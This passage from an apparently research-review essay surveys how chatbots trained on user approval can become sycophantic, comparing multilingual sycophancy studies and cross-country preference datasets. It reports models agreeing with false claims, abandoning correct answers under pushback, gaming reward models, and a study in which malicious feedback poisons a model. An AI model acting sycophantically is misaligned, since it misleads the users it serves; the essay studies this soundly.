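The signal can also come from very few people. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase means going from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. A community that uses the chatbot a lot but rarely leaves hearts would have little influence on this reward. Raters could also abuse their influence. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback can spread false information to all of a model's users. In a language with few raters, a handful of hostile accounts could supply a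 large share of the feedback.

### Whether language could mark out a group

Williams and colleagues gave their model a profile of each user. A chatbot can distinguish Hindi writers from English writers without a profile, because the language is visible in every message. If Hindi writers rewarded agreement more often than English writers, training could make the chatbot more sycophantic only in Hindi.

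Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of prompts are in Hindi and the rest are in English, and that the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time in both languages. Raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time in Hindi but 40% of the time in English. If the reward model learns these preferences exactly and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the trained model agrees 96% of the time in Hindi and less than 1% of the time in English. Across all prompts, agreement falls from 30% to under 3%. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would think the training had almost eliminated sycophancy and would miss the increase in Hindi.

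Hindi writers might approve of more false answers because they have fewer sources in Hindi to check them against, rather than because they like flattery more. The simulated customers similarly could not see that their booking had failed.

There is some evidence that models respond to clues about who the user is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a dubious claim, with or without a paragraph describing the invented person who wrote it. The description raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect. But the study only tested profiles, so it does not show whether models would treat a language in the same way.

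No study here shows a model learning to treat a language community differently because of its feedback, and there are reasons to doubt that a model would separate communities as cleanly as in the example. The vulnerable users in the simulation all rewarded the same behaviour, whereas Hindi writers disagree with one another, so language would predict a person's approval much less well. There may also be too little data. Meta's reward model learned from 100,000 replies with hearts, so a language with 2% of them would have only 2,000, covering every topic. With so few examples, the model might apply what it had learned from other languages, which raises the separate problem of averaging across groups that differ.

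Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviours learned in one setting often appeared in others. If sycophancy carries over between languages in the same way, people writing in Hindi would mostly get the level of sycophancy that English feedback had produced. That level might be better or worse for them than the one that training on their own ratings would produce.

It is not always bad for a model to treat groups differently. The same ability lets it learn that people who write like Asha reward agreement and that they prefer short replies in mixed Hindi and English. Removing every trace of language from the reward would stop the model from learning to agree with them more, but also from learning how they like its replies written.

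### Using approval without simply maximising it

User approval carries useful information. OpenAI noted after the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Peng and colleagues also got improvements from WildChat users' reactions. A company that ignored feedback from a new market would miss many complaints about stiff Hindi or replies in the wrong language.

Developers can use feedback to find errors without letting users' approval decide what is correct. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. A language model with web access checks the new model's answers to the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors on this test than the previous model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which appears to be the version for free and Go users, made about 30% fewer. However, users flag only the errors they notice.

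OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On fixed test prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. But the router, which chooses the GPT-5 model that answers each message, was still trained on which replies users preferred and when they switched models, as well as on measured correctness.

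Later tests cover emotional reliance, where a chatbot encourages an unhealthy attachment to itself. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update that added one of these tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* included a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. Project Lily's human reviewers also mark replies down for sycophancy.

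At Meta, Han and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the weight on hearts low. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness. That should stop needless goodbyes, but it would prevent false agreement only if the helpfulness model gave such replies low scores.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with a judge that followed such instructions for 20 values. The Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite of each value. The difference was small,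 even though the researchers had picked values that were likely to cause problems.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used another language model to rate agreement and flattery, and reports no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time among the models it compares. This result and OpenAI's own figures suggest that developers can contain sycophancy, at least on average. OpenAI reported its GPT-5 results separately for free and paying users, but did not break them down by language.

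## Tests of sycophancy across languages

Outside researchers have begun to compare how readily models agree with users in different languages. They test finished models, so they can show in which languages sycophancy is higher, but not whether training on users' chats caused it.

### Six models in 38 languages

The largest comparison is *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers at IIT Gandhinagar in India and the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. They tested six open models on 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, using 150 prompts per topic in each of 38 languages, for a total of about 1.1 million test items across the six models.

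Each prompt states an opinion and invites the model to agree. In one, the user plans to evade tax through an offshore company and asks whether taxation is basically theft. The researchers wrote two fixed replies, one that agrees and one that disagrees or refuses, and had translation software put everything into the other languages. The model writes nothing. It only assigns a probability to each token of the two replies, and each reply gets a score:

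score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, given the prompt, and N is the number of tokens. Dividing by N keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. If the agreeing reply scores higher, the item counts as sycophantic. Shah and colleagues chose this method because replies in poorly supported languages can be so garbled that a reader can't tell agreement from confusion.

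The researchers sorted the languages into three tiers. The top tier has 19 languages, and the middle tier has 14, including Hindi and Bengali. The bottom tier has five languages that are nearly absent from the data used to train assistants: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent | Gap between first and last, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
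| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 |

All six models had their highest sycophancy rates in the nearly absent languages. Two of them, Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, showed almost no gap between the first two tiers. Sarvam-M's developers built it for Indian languages, and 11 of the 14 languages in the middle tier come from South Asia. Gemma 3 also had training aimed at some of these languages. Targeted training therefore seems able to close the gap for particular languages, but the benefit did not extend to the nearly absent ones.

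The gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. For Qwen it was 19.8 points on topics such as drug use and illegal activities, and 18.2 on neutral topics such as entertainment.

### What the score measures

A model that understood nothing and chose at random would score 50%. The rates for nearly absent languages run from 35% to 57%, so a loss of understanding could explain much of the increase. Sarvam-M's rate rose from 20.5% to 56.8%, which may mean that it stopped preferring the correcting reply without gaining much of a preference for the agreeing one.

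Several models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Chance can't explain rates that high, but the wording of the replies might. In the tax example, the agreeing reply opens with "Yes" and repeats more of the user's words than the refusal does. Language models tend to give repeated words a high probability, so a model that barely understood Khmer could favour the agreeing reply just because it echoes the prompt.

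The test also counts a tiny difference in score as much as a huge one. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models rank fixed statements by probability, the first and second choices are usually almost tied. It also finds that, as models grow, these rankings improve differently from the answers models give when asked. A model might score the fixed sentence that supports tax evasion slightly higher and still refuse when it writes its own reply.

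Translation quality is another possible problem. Two volunteers per language checked the translations and gave the same rating 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how many translations were good. The translation software also differed between tiers. The program NLLB handled 11 of the 14 low-resource languages and none of the high-resource ones. But bad translations can't fully explain the gap for the middle tier, because Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did well on the same texts.

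### Whether splitting words causes sycophancy

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, tends to be high in languages with little training text. Shah and colleagues found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen were more sycophantic in languages with higher fertility. They argue that splitting words into many tokens blurs the meaning of a prompt, so the model doesn't produce the refusals it learned mainly in English.

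Splitting could also distort the score. Suppose a model assigns both replies a total log-probability of −60. If the agreeing reply has 30 tokens and the correcting one has 24, their averages per token are −2.0 and −2.5, and the test records sycophancy. Even closely matched texts can split differently. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied models that split "admires" into two tokens but keep "admire" as one. They analysed such verbs separately and, in their main results, added up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Averaging could favour the split form, because the second part of a word is often easy to predict from the first.

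This would not favour agreement in every language, because both replies are in the same language and both get split. It matters only where one is split more than the other. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the general problem: adding up log-probabilities favours short texts, and dividing by the number of tokens replaces that bias with one that depends on how the words are split.

A simple remedy is to divide by the length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains that this removes the dependence on tokens. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, uses this method for models without assistant training and has assistant-trained models write out an answer. Shah and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could rescore the same replies using byte length and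 see how much of the gap remains.

Even if the gap holds up, it will be hard to show that token splitting causes it. Shah and colleagues call the success of Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M causal evidence, because both models split Indian languages into fewer tokens. But both also had more training in those languages, which could produce the same result. *The Token Tax* (2025) has the same problem in its results on accuracy. Ten models tended to do worse in languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word), but those languages also had less training data. Shah and colleagues' measure of fertility is also questionable, because it counts tokens between spaces, and Burmese, Khmer and Lao do not put a space after every word.

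They also found that a language's family and script predict its sycophancy rate much better than its tier alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 13 of the 38 languages have a script that no other language in the test uses. A statistical model with a separate term for each script will fit those 13 languages perfectly, whatever the reason for their rates.

A small experiment in Hindi provides some evidence against splitting as the explanation. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, gave four open models 50 prompts in English and in Hindi adapted to Indian usage. The models chose the sycophantic answer 12 to 16 percentage points more often in Hindi. Sattigeri also tested one model, a version of Qwen built for coding, on a literal Hindi translation. It chose the sycophantic answer 0% of the time in English, 2% in literal Hindi and 16% in adapted Hindi.

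The adapted prompts mostly used more formal and deferential phrases, such as "it is my belief" in place of "I think". Both Hindi versions use the same script and mostly the same words, so they should split into similar numbers of tokens. The deferential tone therefore seems to have mattered more than the language in this model. But the whole difference between the Hindi versions comes from seven prompts, and the answer key has errors. For example, it lists hockey as India's national sport, although India has never officially chosen one.

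### Giving in and not knowing

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) distinguishes two cases in which a model drops its answer because a user objects. The paper calls it true sycophancy if the original answer was correct, and uninformed deference if the model lacked the knowledge to answer. To separate the two, Pokharel and Agrawal first asked each model multiple-choice questions without pressure, then challenged every answer in four ways, for example by saying that most people disagreed.

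A study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5.4 mini in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, with 100 questions from each of two datasets. One dataset, TruthfulQA, covers common misconceptions. Qwen answered 70 of the 100 TruthfulQA questions correctly in English, then gave up the correct answer in 64.3% of the challenges. These cases of true sycophancy make up 45% of all Qwen's English trials on this dataset (0.70 × 0.643).

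| Qwen in English on TruthfulQA | Kept its answer | Changed its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at first (70%) | Robust: 25% | True sycophancy: 45% |
| Wrong at first (30%) | Honest uncertainty: about 8% | Uninformed deference: about 22% |

The bottom row is an estimate that assumes Qwen changed its wrong answers in English at the same rate as across all six languages (74%).

Qwen's rate of changed answers in English was about 67%, and two-thirds of those changes started from a correct answer. Llama's overall rate on TruthfulQA across the six languages was similar, at 65%, but nearly two-thirds of its changes started from a wrong answer. A test that counted only changed answers would miss this difference. Llama mostly needs better knowledge, while Qwen in English needs to keep its correct answers.

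Uninformed deference is also less harmful than it sounds, because in 40–45% of these cases the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. The challenges never suggested a particular answer, so a model that lacked the knowledge was more or less guessing again. But a user like Asha, who tells the chatbot what she believes the law says, would probably pull its guess towards her mistake.

On TruthfulQA, Qwen gave up correct answers most often in English, its best language, and least often in Japanese, at 10.4%. This is evidence against the idea that sycophancy is worst in a model's weakest languages. On the second dataset, a multilingual test of general knowledge, Qwen's rates were 62.7% in English and 25.5% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini's rates varied much less across languages, from 16% to 26% on TruthfulQA and from 14% to 30% on the second dataset.

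One possible reason is that Qwen was trained more in English to accept users' corrections. But Alibaba, its Chinese developer, presumably also trained it heavily in Chinese, and in Chinese it gave up only 22% of its correct TruthfulQA answers. Pokharel and Agrawal did not test any explanation.

These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who put all six of these languages in their top tier. Qwen could give in more in English than in Japanese and still do worse in Burmese than in either. The studies also measured different things, since one challenged factual answers and the other invited agreement with opinions. Shah and colleagues did not check what their models knew, so their high rates in Burmese or Khmer could be mostly uninformed deference. Running the four-cell test in those languages would show whether they are.

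### Commercial models in six languages

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (March 2026), Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad compared three commercial models from 2024. They took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism and asked each model whether it agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts and sorted the replies.

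| Share of opinions the model agreed with | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 18% | 11% | 3% |
| Arabic | 45% | 36% | 21% |
| Chinese | 18% | 43% | 8% |
| French | 18% | 43% | 12% |
| Spanish | 25% | 35% | 4% |
| Portuguese | 10% | 2% | 6% |

All three models agreed more in Arabic than in English. GPT-4o mini agreed with 118 of the opinions in exactly one language, which was Arabic for 74 of them and English for two. A user who tested it only in English would have missed most of these cases.

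Much of this may not be sycophancy. The prompts attribute each opinion to "one of my friends", so agreeing does not flatter the user. Some of the opinions are also widely accepted, such as the view that men and women should have equal rights.

The amount of training text can't explain the whole pattern either. Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish but 2% in Portuguese, two closely related languages that both have plenty of text. Small differences in translation may have mattered more. In the example that Aldahlawi and colleagues print, the Spanish version omits the question "What is your stance on this?" and ends with the three options.

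### What models write in Hindi and Yoruba

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines replies that models wrote themselves, including replies in Hindi and Yoruba, two languages with less training text. The researchers gave seven models false statements from a translated knowledge test. In some prompts, a student or professor mentioned the false statement while asking for search terms or papers to read. Another model then marked every phrase in the replies that corrected, praised or confirmed the statement.

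Across the five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), the models pushed back in 65% of these replies. In Hindi, Yoruba and Chinese, most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly, for instance by calling the claim "controversial". Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi. A test that measured only whether the model corrected the user would miss these differences.

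The researchers then showed some of the replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably made people doubt the false statement. Even then, they rated it inaccurate less than half the time, compared with 29% of the time after an indirect correction. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly clearly changed people's minds. A soft correction may therefore work better in some languages than in others. The researchers left Hindi and Yoruba out of this part because models did not consistently write naturally in them.

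Models are sometimes more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, but *Pushback in a Haystack* cites earlier work in which models corrected false assumptions about health more often in Hindi. The results seem to depend on the topic, the model and how people ask, so no single figure describes how sycophantic chatbots are in Hindi.

### From agreement to training data

If a chatbot agrees too readily with users in some language and they approve, the agreement appears as a success in the chat logs. Training on those logs could then preserve or strengthen the habit, for the reasons given in the section on approval.

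This could happen even if people everywhere had the same tastes. Suppose users state 1,000 false claims in English and 1,000 in Burmese, and the model agrees with 20% of the English claims and 50% of the Burmese ones. Suppose also that, in both languages, users approve of 30% of the replies that agree with them and 20% of the replies that correct them.

| Language | Approved replies that agree | Approved replies that correct | Agreement among approved replies |
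| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 60 | 160 | 27% |
| Burmese | 150 | 100 | 60% |

If a developer trained the model to imitate the approved replies, agreement would rise from 20% to about 27% in English and from 50% to about 60% in Burmese. The developer could not tell from the log whether the model would otherwise have answered correctly, because either way the log would show a false claim followed by agreement and thanks. Misread feedback and soft corrections could add to the problem. A user who missed a polite hint in Hindi might thank the chatbot for confirming a mistake, and training would then favour corrections that people don't notice.

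This link between a model's agreement with users and its later training is an inference, since none of these studies looked at how users reacted in real conversations or trained a model on their reactions. Training on user feedback might instead reduce false agreement if Burmese speakers noticed it and complained.

A developer with access to chat logs could directly test the link between user approval and sycophancy. Native speakers would pick out conversations in which a user states a checkable false claim, and mark whether the model agreed or corrected it. The main measurement would be how much higher the approval rate is after agreement than after correction in each language. Asking the model the same questions neutrally would separate sycophancy, where it can answer correctly but agrees with the user anyway, from cases where it agrees because it lacks the information. The developer could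 then train two copies of the model, one with the approval data from a given language and one without, and compare how often each agrees with new false claims in that language.

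## Preference data collected across countries and languages

A developer can also find out what speakers of a language want by showing them several replies and asking which is best. This lets the developer choose whom to ask, which a chat log does not. The most detailed public attempt is Meta's Community Alignment project, which began with a survey in five countries.

### A survey in five countries

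For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to match each country's adults by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four replies to each. Participants read in their country's main language, except in India, where half read in Hindi and half in English.

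Three of the four replies to each request were designed to differ from one another. For 70% of the requests, they varied along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression. One reply leaned toward one end of the dimension, another leaned toward the opposite end, and the third was balanced. The fourth was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

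People disagreed widely within each of the five countries, but the spread of preferences was similar across them. In the World Values Survey, the same two dimensions do separate countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the survey covers God and abortion, while their requests were about things like travel and writing.

Some of the variation within countries is probably noise. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, an average American's score on each would be based on about three choices. With so few choices, someone who picked at random could easily score as very traditional or very secular.

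How often participants picked the default reply also varied by country, which the main analysis does not show. Italians picked it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The default reply may have suited Americans best, or Indian participants may have chosen more randomly.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge the values in their replies. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The researchers report that the models matched only 41% of human preferences, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models did. The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' replies, since the default reply was popular. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies.

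### Replies that nobody offers

People can only vote for replies they are shown. Suppose 1,000 people in Lucknow compare two replies in formal Hindi, and 700 choose the shorter one. The Bradley–Terry rule then scores the shorter reply 0.85 higher. Suppose also that 900 of them would have preferred a reply in mixed Hindi and English, like the one Asha asked for. No comparison includes that reply, so any score for it fits the votes equally well. Another million votes on the same two replies would make the 0.85 more precise but would not help score the mixed reply. A real reward model would estimate the missing score from similar replies, but the votes could not correct a bad estimate.

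Developers usually collect preferences by drawing several replies independently from a model. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies this way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival-oriented one. An ordinary chat shows only one reply, which on these figures would be traditional between 4% and 15% of the time. A log of thumbs-up ratings would therefore contain little evidence about whether people wanted such replies.

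The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which each reply in a set makes similar replies less likely. They asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53%.

They also tested whether more varied replies help a model learn. For each of the four values, GPT-4o picked the reply that best fitted it, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model to express the value better than the original, where 50% means no change. Results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, trained with direct preference optimisation.

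| Value to learn | Independent replies from one model | Independent replies from 21 models | Varied replies from one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model told to vary its replies was more useful than 21 models without that instruction. GPT-4o both chose the replies and graded the results, so the experiment shows that variety makes a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the trained models.

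The method can also miss replies that the model doesn't generate. A model told to vary the values in its replies might still write all four in formal Hindi. A vote between those four doesn't record a request for something else, but chat logs can, because users can describe what is missing. Asha asked for simpler, mixed language, and the student in Curaçao demanded Papiamentu.

### Who supplied the Community Alignment data

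Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the public Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, collected in two rounds in 2025. Annotators chose among four replies, all generated by Llama 3.3 70B, first to set prompts and then to prompts they wrote themselves. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, whereas Anthropic's HH-RLHF is entirely in English.

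At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagreed. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices, which could help researchers tell whether they disliked the content or the wording.

India supplied the most annotators, 1,192, but they were far from typical of the country. About 69% were men, 74% were aged 18 to 34, and 82% had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. Only 4% were 55 or over. In all five countries, annotators in this age group struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. A balanced subset of 775 Indian annotators lowers the share of men to 54% but does not correct for education.

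Annotators also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to write their explanations in it. Indian annotators could work only in Hindi or English, although 26% were Dravidian, a group whose languages include Tamil and Telugu. The resulting sample resembles ChatGPT's users in India, who are young and mostly male. Paying annotators does not by itself bring in the people missing from chat logs.

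### Disagreement within a country

An earlier dataset, PRISM, gives more detail on how groups differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries to talk to 21 models and rate the replies. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss personal values or controversial subjects in many of the 8,011 conversations.

The models' rankings varied by participants' region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. In Meta's survey, by contrast, countries were similar, perhaps because people differ less by country on travel tips than on abortion. The regional differences may also be partly noise, since the groups were small and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy.

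They then simulated panels of 100 Americans, each of which picked a single model for everyone. Panels of men tended to pick models that the population as a whole rated lower than the ones representative panels picked. Compared with the representative panels' choices, the models that all-white panels picked did better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panels.

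No model was most people's favourite. Even the most popular one among Americans had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others.

The effects of belonging to different demographic groups also combine differently from one country to another. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses *HUMAINE*, a framework for comparing models by demographic group, to examine how often people judged two replies to be equally good. In the United States, the effects of age and politics were largely independent, with an interaction of 7.0%. In the United Kingdom, the interaction was 35.2%, so adding the effect of being young to that of being left-wing would not predict how young left-wing voters behaved. A sample of Hindi speakers could likewise have the right proportions of women and of older people but too few older women.

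### Earlier training and its unequal effects

Most chat models were not trained on feedback from balanced panels. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine open models at different stages of training to see how post-training affected different groups.

The first test covered English dialects and used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The models had to guess the word from conversations in American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before post-training, they guessed correctly about 5% to 8% of the time in every dialect. After training on example replies, one version of Mistral gained 36.3 percentage points in American English, 27.9 in Nigerian English and 20.3 in Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1, and later training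 on preferences changed it little.

This training helped everyone, but Americans most. It may have exposed an existing gap rather than created one, because a model that almost always fails cannot do much worse in one dialect than in another.

Ryan and colleagues also compared models' answers with those of people in seven countries on 245 survey questions. Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before post-training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterwards. The models also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Three of the four final chat models were trained on preferences from GPT-4, so American users did not directly cause the shift.

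A reward model's opinions do not always carry over to the model trained with it. The reward model used to train Starling, a chat model, ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, but Starling did not. Ryan and colleagues think this is because Starling's training prompts did not include questions about countries. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries change with the context, and that a bias towards the richer countries of the Global North does not appear reliably.

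The results for languages are more encouraging. Tülu 2, a chat model built on Llama 2, was meant to be trained in English, but 13.1% of its example replies were in other languages. Most of these, 141,970 examples, came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. After training on the examples, the model got better at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested and at finding answers in a text in six of them. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse at finding answers in a text in six languages.

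This accidental help has limits. Tülu's data included only 71 Bengali examples out of about 1.3 million, and the model's score for finding answers in Bengali texts fell by 8.2%.

This is some of the best public evidence that conversations in other languages can improve a later model in those languages. But Ryan and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways and did not retrain Tülu without the ShareGPT chats. ChatGPT was also much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model that learned from its replies. A company that trained its best model on that model's old replies would not have this advantage.

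### Cross-lingual transfer

Cross-lingual transfer could spare a developer from collecting feedback in every language. A model uses the same parameters to write in English and in Hindi, so if it learns from English feedback to answer the question before giving background, it may start doing so in Hindi too.

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere trained versions of Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, on preferences in English alone, in five languages or in all 23. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained models' replies with the original model's.

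When the model wrote new replies during training, preference data in more languages led to stronger transfer to the languages left out. With English preferences alone, the trained model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%, with the rest tied. With the same number of preferences spread over five languages, it won 54.9% and lost 35.5% in the remaining 18. With direct preference optimisation, which used a fixed set of replies, moving from one language to five made little difference.

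Aya's pre-training and example replies had already covered all 23 languages, so the languages left out were missing only from the preference data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feedback in English would help a model with very little ability in Burmese.

Dang and colleagues machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into 22 other languages. For each prompt, one Cohere model wrote a reply in English, which was then machine-translated, and a stronger Cohere model wrote a reply directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model, rather than native speakers, chose between the two replies, and it rejected the translated one 91% of the time.

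Aya could therefore learn to avoid the stiff language of machine translation, which would help someone like Asha. But it could not learn what Hindi speakers value, because nobody asked them. The test prompts also avoided cultural and geographic references, so better scores would not show whether the model had become more useful for a question about renting in Lucknow.

More data did not always help. When the researchers raised the number of prompts from 50,000 to 230,000 across all 23 languages, the win rate with the better method fell from 54.0% to 53.4%, and performance dropped sharply later in that training run. They suspect the model had learned to produce replies that their reward model scored too highly, perhaps in languages it scored less accurately.

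### Feedback that people volunteer

The French government runs one of the largest public collections of preferences in a language other than English. Its website, compar:IA, works like Chatbot Arena, and visitors need no account and are not paid. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French and 8.6% in English. Only 1,240 were in Danish and 384 in Arabic, but the team has adapted the site for other languages and plans to publish data from Denmark first.

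Volunteers are no more typical of a country than paid annotators. Schools and universities use the site widely, and almost a third of prompts concern science or education. The team expected over 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national course on digital skills. They could add a large amount of French data, but the data would then represent mostly students.

Votes also don't record why a voter preferred a reply. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of the site's French votes. Replies with more bold text and more varied vocabulary were more likely to win, even after accounting for length and which model wrote the reply. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Voters may prefer bold text because it makes an answer easier to read or just because they like how it looks, and the votes don't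 show which.

FeeL (2025) is a smaller, open project by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face, IBM, Cohere and other institutions. Users chat in their own language, rate the replies and can rewrite the bad ones. This means a Hindi speaker can supply a mixed-language reply when the model doesn't offer one.

But few people took part. FeeL's public dataset, last updated in July 2025, has about 1,220 rows and no published breakdown by language. The project promised to keep improving a model with this feedback, but the only model on its page predates the launch, and the chat service shows an error.

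*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes ShareLM's browser extension, which collects conversations and is designed to give users control over them. The extension stores chats on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can rate or delete them, and then adds them to a public dataset. Users can later ask to have their chats removed, but other people may already have downloaded copies.

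The collection has over 2.3 million conversations from more than 40 models. Most come from existing datasets such as WildChat, so the total is a poor guide to how many people volunteered. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give no counts by language. The extension worked only with some websites for open models, so it excluded ChatGPT, the chatbot most people in a new market would use.

Volunteers do cover many languages when the task is simpler. Data Is Better Together's *FineWeb2-C Leaderboard* lists 58,125 ratings by 452 people in 122 languages, an average of only 476 per language. The volunteers rated how educational web pages are, which helps developers select text for pre-training, but they did not rate chatbot replies.

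Studies of African and Indigenous languages show that even a few speakers can give useful feedback. *Feriji* (2024), which presents a translator from French to Zarma, a West African language, surveyed 104 Zarma speakers. They criticised the translations' fluency and raised the problem of access for people who cannot read, who would not appear in logs of typed chats. For *ChrEnTranslate* (2021), a translator between Cherokee and English, four experts provided 216 pieces of feedback. They could correct translations as well as rate them, so the team could train on the corrected text.

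The terms for sharing feedback matter most for small languages. France publishes its data under an open licence but bars developers from training on replies by proprietary models. ShareLM and FeeL also publish what people submit. A local university can use open data to build a Hindi or Zarma model, but a foreign company can use the same data without giving anything back. A community that wanted a say in who trains on its language would need a more restrictive licence, and might then have less influence on the chatbots its members already use.

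### Paid, volunteered and everyday feedback

| | Paid annotators | Volunteers on a voting site | Everyday users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | People who pass the recruiter's checks | People who visit the site, often for a class | People who already use the chatbot |
| What they judge | Several replies, partly to set prompts | Two replies to their own question | Usually one reply to their own question |
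| What they can add | Written reasons, if asked | Mostly just a vote | Corrections and requests in their own words |
| Who or what is missing | People without English or confidence with software | The voters' backgrounds and reasons | Non-users, and replies the model never offers |

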